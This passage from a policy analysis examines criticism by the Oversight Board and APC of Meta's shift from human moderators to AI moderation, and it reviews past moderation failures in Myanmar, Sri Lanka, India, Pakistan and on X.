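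The Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in crisis or long-running conflict, or in repressive countries until it could show that it protected contributors' privacy. It urged "extreme caution" where society is divided in several ways at once. Speakers of many under-served languages live in such countries. If Meta follows the advice, they won't get the notes soon, and they will be better off without them as long as Meta keeps paying for fact-checkers.

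### Is South Asia a warning about AI?

APC argues that by cutting integrity staff and handing moderation to AI, Meta is endangering people in South Asia, where its past failures have contributed to violence. It says the plan would replace 90% of content moderation, which overstates what the *Financial Times* reported. Its examples also involve several different problems.

| APC's example | What went wrong | Could better AI have helped? |
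|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2017 | Too few Burmese reviewers, and software that read Burmese badly | Yes |
| Sri Lanka, 2018 | Two people to review Sinhala | Yes, at least with open calls for violence |
| Politicians' posts in India, 2020 | Facebook hesitated to apply its rules to members of the ruling party | Hardly |
| Anti-Muslim ads in India, 2024 | Meta approved 14 of 22 test ads in five languages | Probably |
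| Abuse in Urdu in Pakistan | Posts stayed up after users reported them | Perhaps, depending on the cause |
| X after 2022 | Staff cuts, but also restored accounts and a different view of moderation | It is not a test of AI |

None of these failures happened because an LLM replaced a competent reviewer. Myanmar and Sri Lanka support APC's point that neglecting a language is dangerous, but they are also among the best arguments for Meta's new systems.

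The Indian ads are the closest thing to a test. They contained derogatory language about Muslims and called for their elimination, in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads, then three more after minor changes. Some of the ads were in English, so language can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could submit similar ads now, withdraw any approved ones before they run, and see whether the new systems do better in each language.

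Pakistan is harder to judge. Urdu has far more speakers and online text than most under-served languages, so a current model should be able to detect an ordinary threat in it. If reported threats still stay up, the cause may be the rules, the threshold for removal or how reports are handled. Finding out which would require examining individual posts and Meta's reasons for leaving them up.

The example of X supports a narrower conclusion than APC draws from it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that counted slurs on X, reported that hate speech rose after Elon Musk bought the company and cut its safety staff. But Musk also let suspended users return and treated moderation as censorship, so the counts don't show how much of the rise came from the staff cuts. X also wasn't replacing those staff with the kind of models Meta uses now.

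APC has a stronger case about the integrity teams. Meta needs staff to answer Trusted Partners, decide when a country is in crisis and argue for enforcing the rules against a powerful politician. Some of the people who did this work may have been among those who left in May.
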